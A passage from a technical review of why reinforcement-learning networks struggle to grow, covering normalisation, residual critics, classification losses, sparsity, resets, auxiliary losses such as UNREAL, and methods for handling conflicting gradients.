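Three further manipulations point the same way. A deeper encoder, which gives the wide dense layer more abstract features, greatly improved the scores. Removing 90% of the weights helped more when the team removed them only after the encoder than when they thinned the whole network. The third change, global average pooling, replaces each feature's grid of values with its average:

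g_c = average of F_c over all positions

F_c is the grid for feature c. In the example, pooling reduces the 7.9 million connections to about 66,000. With pooling, Rainbow improved as its dense layers grew up to eight times wider, and it kept its performance with an extra dense layer. Two other findings are correlations: the agents with pooling had fewer dormant neurons, and maps of the pixels that most influenced their decisions highlighted relevant objects instead of background.

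The two diagnoses are partly compatible, since a badly trained connection to the encoder could also weaken the gradients that reach it, but neither explains all the results. In the CIFAR-10 test, deep and shallow networks of the same width had the same connection to the encoder, and only the deep ones collapsed. Multi-skip also succeeded without shrinking the connection, and it sent the flattened features to more layers. However, Sokar and Castro reproduced the drop by widening a single layer, without adding depth that could weaken the gradients. They did not compare fixed with changing targets, so their experiments don't show whether the wide connection would do harm in a stationary problem.

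Sokar and Castro limit their claim to agents that learn from pixels. Agents that receive compact measurements of a robot's body can also degrade, even though they have no convolutional encoder. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests SimBa, a network design that already includes normalisation and skip connections. Scores fell as the networks grew beyond about 17 million weights. On a humanoid running task, enlarging the networks from 4.5 million to 109 million weights also lowered the critic's effective rank.

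### Prediction and bootstrapping in the same agent

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, enlarged the parts of one agent separately, using two difficult tasks with a simulated dog and a humanoid. The agent's encoder learns by predicting the next state, the reward and whether the episode will end, while its critic learns from bootstrapped targets. Both learn from the same changing stream of experience.

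With layer normalisation and skip connections, ordinary training worked for the encoder even at the largest size tested. The critic degraded as it grew, despite the same changes. This agrees with Sokar and colleagues' finding that moving targets matter more than moving data, although the comparison is not perfectly controlled because the encoder and critic have different inputs and jobs. Prediction targets were not sufficient on their own, since the encoder's effective rank collapsed without layer normalisation.

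A bootstrapped critic can also fail without fading gradients or dormant neurons. In Bjorck and colleagues' large heads, the gradients grew and spiked instead of shrinking. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained Soft Actor-Critic on three robot tasks with noise added to the observations and actions. Plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training, but in the hardest noisy settings the main problem was unstable bootstrapping. Combining two remedies, resets and layer normalisation, worked worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise.

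## Architectures and losses that let reward-trained networks grow

If larger agents fail because their gradients shrink or their value estimates grow out of control, it may be possible to fix them without a more informative reward. Since 2024, several groups have kept reward as the training signal and changed the layers, the loss or the connections between units. Almost all of the growth has been in critics, the networks that estimate value, and the largest critic trained this way has a billion weights. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots and Atari games.

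### Normalisation and residual blocks

Bjorck and colleagues rescued their larger heads by limiting how far each layer could stretch its input. To find changes that would also work on harder tasks, Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, trained over 15,000 agents. The result was BRO, a version of Soft Actor-Critic with a critic made of residual blocks, which are groups of layers with skip connections. Layer normalisation follows each dense layer in these blocks:

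LN(h) = (h − mean of h) / (standard deviation of h)

Here h is the list of the layer's outputs. If a large update doubles every output, their mean and standard deviation double too, so the next layer receives the same numbers as before. BRO also shrinks all weights slightly at each update, resets its networks periodically, and explores actions whose value is uncertain.

Nauman and colleagues compared three critics inside this agent on tasks with a simulated dog, where the highest possible return is 1,000:

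| Critic | Final return | Gradient norm | Average value estimate | Error against bootstrapped targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual blocks with layer normalisation | 764 | 36 | 58 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 74 | 88 | 154 | 43,100 |
| Plain network | 167 | 96,100 | 120,000 | 60,300,000 |

If γ is 0.99 and each step earns at most 1 point, the discounted return cannot exceed 100. The plain critic's average estimate was more than a thousand times that limit. Spectral normalisation, which had worked for Bjorck and colleagues, kept the gradients moderate here but gave the lowest return, so moderate gradients do not guarantee that an agent learns.

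The team varied BRO's critic from 0.55 million to 26 million weights, and performance rose substantially up to about 5 million, then levelled off. Enlarging the critic was also more efficient than training more on the same experience. With one update per step of experience, the largest critic did significantly better than a small one with 15 updates per step, and took a third of the time. But the same critic performed poorly in a standard Soft Actor-Critic agent without BRO's other changes.

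A different arrangement of the same parts removed that restriction. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, put the normalisation at the start of each block:

x′ = x + f(LN(x))

Here x is the block's input, x′ is its output, and f is a pair of dense layers. x itself passes through each block unchanged, so a direct path runs from the first block to the last. SimBa also puts all observations on a common scale and normalises the features again before the output.

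On three humanoid tasks, Soft Actor-Critic with plain networks got worse as the networks grew from 0.1 million to 17 million weights. With SimBa networks and no other change to the algorithm, it kept improving. On a set of hard dog and humanoid tasks, adding skip connections to a plain network raised the average return by 50 points, adding layer normalisation raised it by 150, and using the full SimBa design raised it by 550, so the parts work better together than separately. SimBa also improved PPO in an open-ended survival game, so the benefit is not limited to agents that learn from stored experience.

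Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to a bias towards simple functions. They gave random inputs to untrained networks and measured how rapidly the outputs fluctuated. Designs with smoother outputs later gained more from extra weights. Smoothness may not be the cause, because this is a correlation across only four designs, and normalisation and skip connections also steady the gradients.

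Both studies found that enlarging the actor did not help and sometimes lowered performance. SimBa's default actor has one block of width 128, while its critic has two blocks of width 512. In these agents, the policy network has stayed small and the growth has been in the critic, which is not needed after training. In DQN and its relatives, the value network also chooses the actions, so enlarging it enlarges the policy network.

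### Keeping the weights at a fixed length

Even with layer normalisation, a layer learns more slowly as its weights grow, although its learning rate stays the same. If the weights grow to ten times their length, normalisation cancels the effect on the next layer, but an update of the same size changes the weights' direction only about a tenth as much. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the size of updates relative to the weights diverged across SimBa's critic, rising in the early layers and falling in the last ones.

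SimbaV2, the successor to SimBa, rescales each weight vector to length 1 after every update and does the same to the features inside the network. It also scales rewards and changes the critic's loss. In tests with critics of 0.3 million to 17.8 million weights, both designs improved as the critic grew on the hard dog and humanoid tasks. On five difficult tasks from HumanoidBench, a set of humanoid robot tasks, the two performed equally at the smallest size, but SimBa stopped improving at larger sizes while SimbaV2 continued to improve.

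Across 57 robot tasks, SimbaV2 at its default size had an average normalised score of 0.892, compared with 0.780 for SimBa. Both default agents have around 5 million weights, so the difference comes from the design, not size. Removing input rescaling lowered SimbaV2's average to 0.809, and returning to the usual squared-error loss lowered it to 0.846.

### Predicting returns by classification

A value function normally outputs one number and learns by regression with a squared-error loss. Supervised networks with hundreds of millions of weights mostly learn by classification. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) tested whether this difference in loss partly explains why value networks are smaller.

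To turn value learning into classification, they divide the range of possible returns into bins. The network gives each bin a probability, and its value estimate is the average of the bins weighted by those probabilities:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ p̂ᵢ zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the return at bin i, and p̂ᵢ is the probability the network gives it. The target has to become a set of probabilities too. Suppose the target is 3 and the nearest bins are at 0 and 10. A probability of 0.7 on the lower bin and 0.3 on the upper one has the right average:

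0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3

The loss is the same cross-entropy that trains an image classifier, with these two probabilities in place of a single correct label. If the network gives each bin a probability of 0.5, its estimate is 5. The gradient for each bin's score is the predicted probability minus the target probability, which is −0.2 for the lower bin and +0.2 for the upper one. Training therefore raises the lower bin's score and lowers the upper bin's. If all the returns and bins were 100 times larger, these gradients would not change, while the gradient of the squared error would be 100 times larger.

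The version that worked best, HL-Gauss, spreads the target over more bins using a bell curve centred on the target value. With bins at every multiple of 10 and the recommended width, a target of 3 puts about 0.13 on the bin at −10, 0.46 on 0, 0.34 on 10 and 0.05 on 20, with the small remainder on bins further out. The average is still 3, but each update now trains several neighbouring bins together.

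This spreading mattered when DQN agents learned 60 Atari games. HL-Gauss did much better than regression, but the two-bin version did worse. Giving the network bins but still training it with squared error brought no gain either. The benefit therefore came from combining the cross-entropy loss with smooth targets, not from the bins themselves.

The advantage of HL-Gauss in larger networks was clearest when one agent learned many tasks. In one experiment, an agent played 63 variants of the game Asteroids for 15 billion frames, with networks ranging from under 2 million weights to 44 million. Beyond a medium-sized network, scores fell significantly with regression but rose slightly with HL-Gauss. In another experiment, a single network learned 40 games from recordings of good play. With regression, scores usually stopped improving after the smallest of three network sizes. With HL-Gauss, they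 kept improving up to the largest, which had 80 million weights and beat the best earlier result by about 45%.

Farebrother and colleagues traced part of HL-Gauss's advantage over regression to noise. Their Atari games normally repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, whatever it chooses. When they switched this off, the two losses performed about equally well. When they added random amounts to the rewards in recorded games, performance fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with regression. Noisy returns are a basic difficulty of credit assignment, so a loss that tolerates them may make larger networks more useful without making the rewards more informative.

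The largest network in the study is a chess-playing Transformer with 270 million weights. It learned from 15 billion positions that the chess program Stockfish had evaluated. This is supervised learning, so the network is not evidence about training from reward.

### Mixtures of experts and missing connections

A mixture of experts replaces one layer with several copies that learn to process different combinations of the features. According to Farebrother and colleagues, Obando-Ceron and others (2024) found that enlarging a convolutional network in the ordinary way lowered its Atari scores, while adding experts raised them. Farebrother's team repeated the set-up on 20 games with 1, 2, 4 or 8 experts, which gave the layer up to eight times as many weights. Switching from regression to HL-Gauss improved the scores by about 30% regardless of the number of experts, and one expert trained with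 HL-Gauss scored higher than eight trained by regression.

Obando-Ceron and others also started with large networks and gradually removed the smallest weights during training, which greatly improved agents that rely on a value function alone. Ma and colleagues, who studied the encoder, critic and actor separately, reported that the method did not carry over to actor-critic agents.

*Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an even simpler method, which removes connections at random before training and never restores them. The tests used SimBa networks on the four hardest dog and humanoid tasks. Sparse networks kept improving with size up to a nominal 109 million weights, while ordinary ones peaked at about 17 million. On some tasks, the large sparse networks got up to 40% more reward than ordinary networks of the same nominal size.

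A sparse network's nominal size includes the connections that were removed. To make the comparison fair, *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* kept the number of trainable weights equal to that of the best ordinary network as the sparse networks grew. The largest sparse network was therefore missing about 84% of its connections and had only about 17 million trainable weights. The gain came from spreading those weights over more units and layers. Small networks of 4.5 million weights did badly when most of their connections were missing, so an agent still needs enough weights to represent the task.

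Ma and colleagues took this further by treating each part of the agent differently. They left the encoder, which learns by prediction, fully connected, and removed a fixed random set of connections from the actor. In the critic, they regularly removed the smallest weights and added connections where the gradients were large. With these changes, an agent with a nominal 362 million weights learned to run as a dog and as a humanoid. The original agent failed completely at that size. Adding only residual blocks prevented this failure, but the sparse connections brought a substantial further gain.

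Much of that agent learned from prediction targets, so its results do not show the effect of reward alone. The same treatment worked in Soft Actor-Critic, which has no prediction loss, and the team used it on the humanoid running task at a nominal 207 million weights. Changing the connections during training helped the critic but harmed the actor, probably because new connections can abruptly change the actor's behaviour, which determines the data that every part of the agent learns from.

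### Periodic resets

Nikishin and colleagues showed that resetting layers to random weights can undo the damage from too much early training. BRO resets whole networks. Researchers disagree about whether a large agent still needs resets. In the BRO study, Nauman and colleagues report that without resets, their largest critic, with 26 million weights, nearly matched the full agent. The SimBa study reports that BRO without resets learned nothing useful at any update rate tested. The results may differ because the SimBa team used only the hardest dog and humanoid tasks, where resets could be essential even if they add little on average.

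SimBa improved as the number of updates per step rose from 2 to 16, even without resets, and resets improved it further. Resets slightly hurt SimbaV2, because the agent had to spend time relearning what they erased. Resets therefore seem to compensate for networks that lose the ability to learn, and to become less useful as the design better preserves that ability. As networks grow, each reset also discards a longer training run.

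### One critic for many tasks

A single robot task may not give a large network enough to learn. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, therefore trained one agent on many tasks at once. Their agent, BRC, combines BRO's residual critic with a classification loss. Along with each observation, it receives a short list of learned numbers that identifies the task. To stop tasks with large rewards from dominating, the training program divides each task's rewards by the highest return the agent has reached on that task so far. In the BRO study, classification losses were unstable and many runs failed to finish, so their success in BRC probably depended on details such as this scaling.

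On nine humanoid tasks, agents trained on a single task stopped improving when the critic reached about 64 million weights, while an agent trained on all nine was still improving beyond 250 million. Plain networks, which lack normalisation and residual blocks, got worse with size even when trained on all nine tasks, so varied experience does not replace those components.

The largest test used 80 tasks with 12 kinds of robot body and compared critics of 16 million, 64 million, 256 million and 1 billion weights. It measured how much experience each critic needed to match TD-MPC2, an agent with a learned world model that had trained on recordings of expert play. The billion-weight critic needed about 64,000 steps per task, almost 100 times fewer than TD-MPC2 had used. Part of this saving came from BRC collecting its own experience, since it did slightly worse than TD-MPC2 when it learned from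 the recordings instead. Comparing BRC's critics with each other gives clearer evidence about the effect of size. Each fourfold increase in weights reduced the experience needed by a roughly similar amount, and the amount needed was still falling at a billion weights.

The team tested every combination of the three main changes to measure how much each contributed: the larger critic, the classification loss and the task identifiers. On average, the larger critic accounted for about 60% of the improvement. That figure includes both the extra weights and the residual design that made them usable, so size alone accounts for less.

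Several things could explain why learning many tasks raises the limit. More tasks supply more rewards, as the argument from information would predict, and require a more complicated value function. The shared agent also makes fewer updates per step of experience, 20 times fewer with 20 tasks, which reduces the risk of overfitting to early data. The experiments do not separate these explanations. Nauman and colleagues did find that gradients from different tasks conflicted less often in larger networks, which eased one of the problems of training.

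### Human-level Atari scores from two hours of play

The best-known case of a larger network helping an agent with little experience is BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"; Schwarzer et al., 2023). It reached human-level scores on Atari 100k, which allows so little experience that one would expect a large network to overfit.

According to the BRO study, BBF performed better with a larger encoder, the part of the agent that turns pixels into features, but Schwarzer and others did not examine a larger value network. BBF trains its encoder with a prediction loss as well as with reward, so its results are a poor test of whether reward alone can train a large network.

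BBF also updates its networks many times per step, uses several real rewards in each target (multi-step targets), changes some settings on a schedule during training, and periodically moves its weights part of the way towards random ones. Its human-level score comes from the whole combination. When Nauman and colleagues tried two of these ingredients in robot control, multi-step targets didn't help, and the schedules gave only marginal gains that varied between tasks. They suspect that multi-step targets matter more on Atari because its rewards are sparser. That would fit the large gains that Park and colleagues found on long tasks where reward depended only on reaching a goal.

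### A thousand layers and a different objective

The networks with up to 1,024 layers mentioned earlier come from *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, by Wang and others (2025). Their agent learns to reach goals by contrastive learning. For each state and action, the training program takes one state that the agent really did reach later and several that come from other episodes. The critic gives each candidate a score, and the loss rewards it for picking out the real one:

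L = −log [ exp f(s, a, g⁺) / Σ exp f(s, a, g) ]

Here f is the critic's score, g⁺ is the state the agent reached, and the sum runs over all the candidates. This is again a cross-entropy loss. The actor learns to choose actions that give the desired goal a high score.

The targets are states that actually occurred, so the method avoids bootstrapping from the network's own estimates. Every episode supplies many targets, even if the agent never reaches the goal it was given, so training doesn't have to wait for a first reward.

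Agents trained by ordinary reward do not seem to gain as much from depth. Ma and colleagues cite the study as showing that critics scale markedly better with this loss than with bootstrapped targets. This agrees with their own finding that an encoder trained by prediction could grow in an agent whose critic could not. An agent can therefore use a very deep network even though the data it gathers keep changing. The result does not show that a thousand layers can be trained from reward, because these layers were trained with a different loss.

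### Transformers and large actors in 2026

Transformers underlie most large supervised models, but they have been difficult to use as critics. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *TQL*. In their critic, each number in the observation and the action is a separate token. At each layer, attention updates every token with a weighted average of all the tokens. In larger critics, nearly all the weight fell on a few tokens, and the value estimates differed sharply between similar actions. On a set of tasks with two cubes, the success rate fell from 46% with the smallest critic to 6% with the largest.

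The remedy is to control the entropy of the attention weights:

H = −Σⱼ Aⱼ log Aⱼ

Here Aⱼ is the weight on token j. With 50 tokens, H is 3.9 if the weights are equal and zero if one token has all the weight. An extra loss term keeps H near a chosen target, and its strength is adjusted separately for each layer. A simpler penalty that always pushed H upwards worked significantly worse, because a critic must also be able to concentrate on the inputs that matter.

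Dong and colleagues trained critics with 0.4, 1, 7 and 26 million weights on recorded data from 25 robot tasks. With entropy control, performance rose by 43% from the smallest critic to the largest. With earlier methods, including plain networks and other Transformers, it fell by 10.6% on average. Changes in the data cannot have caused this drop, because the data were fixed, but the bootstrapped targets still changed during training.

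The difficult tasks remained hard even with larger critics. TQL succeeded in 67% of attempts with two cubes but only 7% with three, which was still the best three-cube result of the ten methods compared. A critic that trains stably still has to link a distant reward to the earlier moves in a long sequence.

Large actors can now be trained too, but with less benefit. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) describes a policy that produces each action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. On simulated humanoid tasks, its actor grew from 290,000 to 106 million weights with no other settings changed. Training remained stable, but the larger actor brought no large improvement with the critic at its original size. This matches the results from BRO and SimBa, and suggests that a small actor is enough for these tasks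 once the critic is good.

### How much of the limit remains

The size at which ordinary agents stop improving has risen quickly. In robot control, it was about 5 million weights for BRO in 2024. In 2025, it was about 64 million for BRC trained on single tasks and more than 250 million for BRC trained on several tasks together. These figures come from different benchmarks, so they do not form a single trend. Performance can also level off because little remains to be gained. BRO had already reached near-optimal policies on several dog and humanoid tasks, so a larger critic could hardly improve the score there. Only a fall in performance, as in the ordinary SimBa networks beyond 17 million weights, shows that size itself has made training worse.

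Supervised models are still far larger. BRC has a billion weights, about six times as many as OpenAI Five had in 2019. But Dehghani and others had trained an image model with 22 billion by 2023, and the language model DeepSeek-R1, released in the same year as BRC, has 671 billion. Most reinforcement learning still uses smaller networks than BRC. Dong and colleagues note that value networks have traditionally had about a million weights, and many of the earlier methods they tested performed best at that size.

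Scaling laws for agents offer some evidence on whether the gains will continue. According to the survey by Ma and colleagues, Rybkin and others (2025) studied Soft Actor-Critic, BRO and a third value-based method, and found regular relationships between the number of updates per step, the amount of experience and the computation needed to reach a given performance. Researchers could therefore use small runs to predict good settings for larger ones, as they do for language models. This suggests that some apparent failures of scaling came from enlarging one part of an agent without adjusting its other settings.

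The survey also reports that, in the scaling laws of Hilton and others, lengthening the task mainly changed the constant in front of the power law and had little effect on the exponent. A longer delay before the reward thus meant that networks of every size needed more training, but it did not much change the rate at which the benefit grew with network size. If that holds beyond the few environments tested, the difficulty of tracing rewards over time increases the amount of experience agents need but does not separately limit the number of weights.

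## Auxiliary tasks that share the agent's network

Normalisation, classification losses and sparse connections help a network use the gradients that reward produces. They help little before the agent finds its first reward, because reward then produces almost no gradient. An auxiliary loss has targets at every step, so it can train the encoder in the meantime.

### One batch with no reward

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, study an agent whose value estimate is a weighted sum of features:

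V(s) = φ(s) · w

Here φ(s) is the list of features that the encoder computes for state s, and w is the weights of the value head. Bootstrapped training changes both in proportion to the temporal-difference error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s):

change in φ(s) ∝ δ × w

change in w ∝ δ × φ(s)

Suppose a state has the features 1 and 0.5, and the head's weights are 0.02 and −0.01, so V(s) is 0.015. The reward is zero, γ is 0.99, and the next state's value estimate is 0.01. Then δ is 0.0099 − 0.015 = −0.0051. The two features receive the signal δ × w, or about −0.0001 and 0.00005.

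This signal soon gets even weaker. If every reward is zero, the correct value is zero everywhere, and the easiest way to predict it is to shrink w. Halving w halves all the value estimates and therefore δ, so the signal to the features falls to a quarter. Lyle and Rowland point out that this can make an agent with sparse rewards stop updating its features almost entirely.

The policy gradient does not help, since the advantages are close to zero too. Many agents have an extra term that favours random actions. This term still produces a gradient, but only pushes the action probabilities towards being equal.

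A second head, with weights of 0.3 and 0.2, could predict some property of the next frame. If it predicts 0.4 and the correct answer is 1, the error is 0.6. With λ = 1, the signal to the features is 0.6 × (0.3, 0.2) = (0.18, 0.12), about 1,900 times as large as the signal from the value head. Backpropagation passes this signal to the encoder's filters, which keep learning until the predictions are accurate.

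The action head still learns almost nothing from this batch, so the agent is not directly more likely to find a reward. The benefit comes after the first reward, when the action and value heads can use features that already describe the screen.

Auxiliary targets can help even when they are random. Lyle and Rowland added heads to Double DQN and trained each one to predict the return under its own randomly generated reward function. They proved that, in a simplified model with infinitely many heads and fixed head weights, such targets stop the features from shrinking to zero when the real reward is absent. On Atari, the random targets helped in games with sparse rewards, most clearly in Montezuma's Revenge. Training was unstable in Seaquest, where rewards are frequent, and *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes this as interference between the random task and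 the real one.

### The four losses of UNREAL

The design that most later work builds on is UNREAL, by Jaderberg and colleagues. It starts from A3C, in which many copies of the agent play in parallel, and adds three losses:

L = L_A3C + λ_PC Σ L_PC + λ_RP L_RP + λ_VR L_VR

The added losses are for pixel control (PC), reward prediction (RP) and value replay (VR). All three train on a replay buffer that holds the agent's last 2,000 steps.

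**Pixel control** divides the central 80 by 80 pixels of the screen into a 20 by 20 grid of cells, each 4 pixels wide. The reward for a cell is the average change in its pixels since the previous frame. An extra head learns to estimate how much total change each action would lead to in each cell, using the same kind of bootstrapped target as DQN. With the 17 actions available in the Labyrinth mazes, the head has 6,800 outputs. Pixel control is therefore a set of 400 small reinforcement learning problems that provide rewards almost all the time. The agent never acts on the estimates, which are used only to train the layers below, including the convolutional encoder and the agent's memory.

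In **reward prediction**, the network classifies the next reward as positive, negative or zero from three consecutive frames. The prediction head bypasses the agent's memory, so it trains only the convolutional encoder. Half of the training sequences end in a reward, however rare rewards are during play.

**Value replay** trains the ordinary value function again on stored sequences. The starting points vary so that each return covers a different stretch of play. This lets the value function quickly use features that reward prediction has just improved.

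### Why reward prediction can use skewed data

Suppose 1% of steps bring a reward. A predictor trained on ordinary play could always predict zero and be right 99% of the time without learning what a reward looks like. Balanced sampling from a full buffer of 2,000 steps would draw each of the 20 rewarding steps 99 times as often as any other step, so always predicting zero would be right only half the time.

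The same sampling would harm the value function, which would learn that rewards follow half of all steps instead of 1%. Because the agent uses its value estimates to calculate returns and advantages, this error would distort the policy gradient. The reward predictor affects the agent only through its gradient, which changes the shared features but not the data or targets for the policy and value heads. Those heads learn from the agent's ordinary play, and value replay also samples without regard to reward. The skewed data can still influence the policy indirectly, by affecting which features the encoder learns.

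Reward prediction can't balance its training samples until the buffer contains at least one reward. Before that, pixel control is the only one of the three losses with a steady supply of varied targets.

### Faster learning in a small network

Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 Labyrinth levels, which include mazes, fruit gathering and laser tag. The mean human-normalised score rose from 54% for A3C to 87% for UNREAL, and the median from 45% to 92%. UNREAL needed on average about a tenth as many steps to match A3C's best score. Adding each loss to A3C improved the results, and using all of them together worked best. UNREAL also worked with a wider range of learning rates than A3C. The paper says the mean score more than doubled, but only the median did.

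On 57 Atari games, UNREAL had a mean score of 880% and a median of 250%, ahead of the best agents of 2016. The mean is much higher than the median because UNREAL scored very high on some games.

The network that produced these results was small, with two convolutional layers, a layer of 256 units, and a 256-unit memory called an LSTM. Based on the layer sizes, it had about 1.2 million weights without the auxiliary heads, close to the upper end of the range that Ha and Schmidhuber gave for agents trained by reward. A3C had the same base network, so the results show that extra losses can train a small network faster and better. Jaderberg and colleagues did not test whether those losses would make a larger network worthwhile.

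### Controlling, predicting and reconstructing pixels

Random targets can keep an encoder learning, but the choice of target can still affect how well the agent performs. On three maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues compared three targets made from the same pixels, tuning each method separately. Learning to control pixel changes worked best, followed by predicting the next pixel changes. Reconstructing the input image from the features led to faster learning than plain A3C at first but lower final scores.

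They suspect that reconstruction makes the network focus on irrelevant parts of the picture. An apple covers few pixels and is rarely in view, while walls, often with animated textures, fill most of the screen. A network can reconstruct such a frame quite accurately and still leave out the apple. This explanation fits the result, but the experiment did not test it directly.

Reconstruction does not always hurt. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) describes a version of Soft Actor-Critic that used image reconstruction as its only auxiliary loss and was competitive with the best agents that learned a model of the environment. Training the encoder on the reconstruction and reinforcement learning losses together worked better than alternating between them with separate gradients. The method also worked well when the images contained irrelevant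 moving content, where learning a world model as an auxiliary loss could hurt performance. That result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that reconstruction wastes effort on irrelevant detail. The two studies used different algorithms and different kinds of image, either of which could explain the disagreement. Later sections cover reconstruction inside world models and losses that predict learned features instead of pixels.

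### Depth and familiar places

In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) chose prediction targets that should be useful for navigation. The first is depth, the distance to whatever is visible at each point of the image. The agent sees only colours and has to predict a coarse 4-by-16 depth map, with each distance sorted into one of eight bands. This gives 64 classification problems per step, whose answers carry up to 192 bits in total.

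The second target is loop closure, which means returning to a place visited earlier in the episode. The label is 1 if the agent is within one square of an earlier position and has been more than two squares away from it in between. To predict this, the network has to keep track of the agent's movement.

The table shows the area under the learning curve, which increases with both learning speed and final score. All three agents have the same two-layer memory, and the depth head is attached to the upper layer.

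| Maze | No auxiliary loss | Reward prediction | Depth prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-shaped, goal in one of four arms | 143 | 128 | 204 |
| Small, fixed goal | 60 | 87 | 104 |
| Large, fixed goal | 60 | 101 | 158 |
| Small, new goal each episode | 46 | 54 | 71 |
| Large, new goal each episode | 37 | 68 | 82 |

The agents with depth prediction did best in every maze. Part of their lead may come from learning stably on the full rewards. A3C was unstable without a cap on rewards, so the other two agents trained with rewards capped at 1, which hides the difference between an apple and a goal. Adding loop closure and a second depth head brought no gain over one depth head on the memory.

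An auxiliary loss also adds gradient updates, which could explain some of the improvement. To check this, Mirowski and colleagues trained a simpler agent, without depth prediction, on twice as many frames in the largest maze. It scored 90, while the agent with depth prediction scored 103. A linear probe decoded position from the simpler agent's memory with 64% accuracy, compared with 72% for the depth agent. Extra updates alone did not close the gap, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss because the simpler agent also had only one memory layer and fewer inputs.

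Supplying depth as an input worked worse than using it as a prediction target, even though the input gives the agent more information when it acts. The network learns to use a depth input only through the reward signal, whereas a depth target provides a gradient that trains the encoder at every step. With depth as a target, the agent also doesn't need the depth sensor after training.

### When losses pull in different directions

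A shared encoder has to serve every loss that trains it, and a step that lowers one loss can raise another. For small steps, this depends on the angle between the two gradients, which researchers measure by its cosine:

cos = (g_main · g_aux) / (‖g_main‖ ‖g_aux‖)

A positive cosine means that a small step down the auxiliary gradient also lowers the main loss. A negative one means that it raises the main loss. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, illustrate this with two shared weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and two simple losses:

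L_main = θ₁² + θ₂²

L_aux = (θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂ − 1)²

The main loss is lowest at (0, 0) and the auxiliary loss at (1, 1). The table shows one step of size 0.1 from each of two starting points, with λ = 1.

| Weights | Main gradient | Auxiliary gradient | Cosine | Main loss before | After a step on the main loss | After a step on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | (2, 0) | 0.89 | 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
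| (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, −2) | −0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The auxiliary loss speeds up learning far from the solution but, at the same weight, undoes progress near the solution. Training on the sum of the two losses ends at (0.5, 0.5), where their gradients cancel and the main loss stays at 0.5.

A smaller λ reduces this problem. In this example both weights end at λ/(1 + λ), so with λ at 0.1 the main loss ends at about 0.017. But a small λ also gives up most of the early benefit. Designers find λ by trial and error, and a good value for one task may be wrong for another. UNREAL's weight for pixel control was between 0.01 and 0.1 in Labyrinth and between 0.0001 and 0.01 on Atari, where the amount of change on the screen varies widely from game to game.

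### Switching the auxiliary loss off

Du and colleagues propose replacing the fixed weight with a gate that turns the auxiliary loss on or off at each update. The training program computes the gradients of both losses for the shared layers. If the cosine between them is zero or more, it uses their sum, and otherwise it uses the main gradient alone. In the example, the gate would keep the auxiliary loss at (2, 1) and drop it at (0.5, 0), so training would continue to (0, 0). Du and colleagues prove that with small enough steps the method still reaches a local minimum of the main loss, although it may take longer than training without the auxiliary loss.

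The gate was tested in 1,000 pairs of small grid worlds. In each pair, a teacher first learned a world with rewards of 5 and 10 points. The 10-point rewards were then removed, and a new agent learned the changed world with the teacher's action probabilities as auxiliary targets. The teacher's navigation skill was still useful, but copying it also led the agent to places that no longer held a reward. After 10,000 steps, an agent trained on reward alone earned slightly more than 1 point per episode. An agent that only copied the teacher earned nothing, and one trained on the sum of the two losses earned about 1 point. An agent trained with the gate earned about 3 points.

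When the teacher came from the same environment and its advice was always right, the gate did worse than simply adding the losses. Single-batch gradients are noisy, so the gate sometimes rejected good advice. This is a particular problem with sparse rewards, because in a batch without reward the main gradient is close to zero and its direction is mostly noise. The cosine is therefore least reliable when the encoder depends most on the auxiliary loss.

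A high cosine similarity between the auxiliary and main gradients does not prove that the auxiliary loss is useful either. Du and colleagues note that an auxiliary gradient pointing in exactly the same direction as the main one only lengthens the step. An auxiliary loss is useful when the network learns something from it that it does not yet learn from the main loss, and a step that briefly raises the main loss could in principle lead to better features later.

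### Removing only the conflicting part

A gate throws away the whole auxiliary gradient, including any part that does no harm. Several newer methods remove only the part that opposes the main gradient:

g̃_aux = g_aux − (g_main · g_aux / ‖g_main‖²) g_main

At (0.5, 0), this turns the auxiliary gradient (−1, −2) into (0, −2), which is perpendicular to the main gradient. A step on the sum now lowers the main loss from 0.25 to 0.20. This is better than the 0.29 from simple addition but worse than the 0.16 from the main gradient alone, because the perpendicular part is large and the step is not very small.

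*DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026) therefore also limits the auxiliary gradient's length relative to the main one. With its most cautious setting, the main loss in the example would fall to about 0.17. The paper applies the method to simulated robots, with an auxiliary loss that penalises abrupt changes between successive actions. Movements became smoother in all 12 combinations of task and algorithm, but returns fell in several, including Hopper and Walker with TD3. The main loss is guaranteed to fall only for one small step with the critic and the data held fixed. Because a smoother policy collects different data, a whole training run may still end with a worse one.

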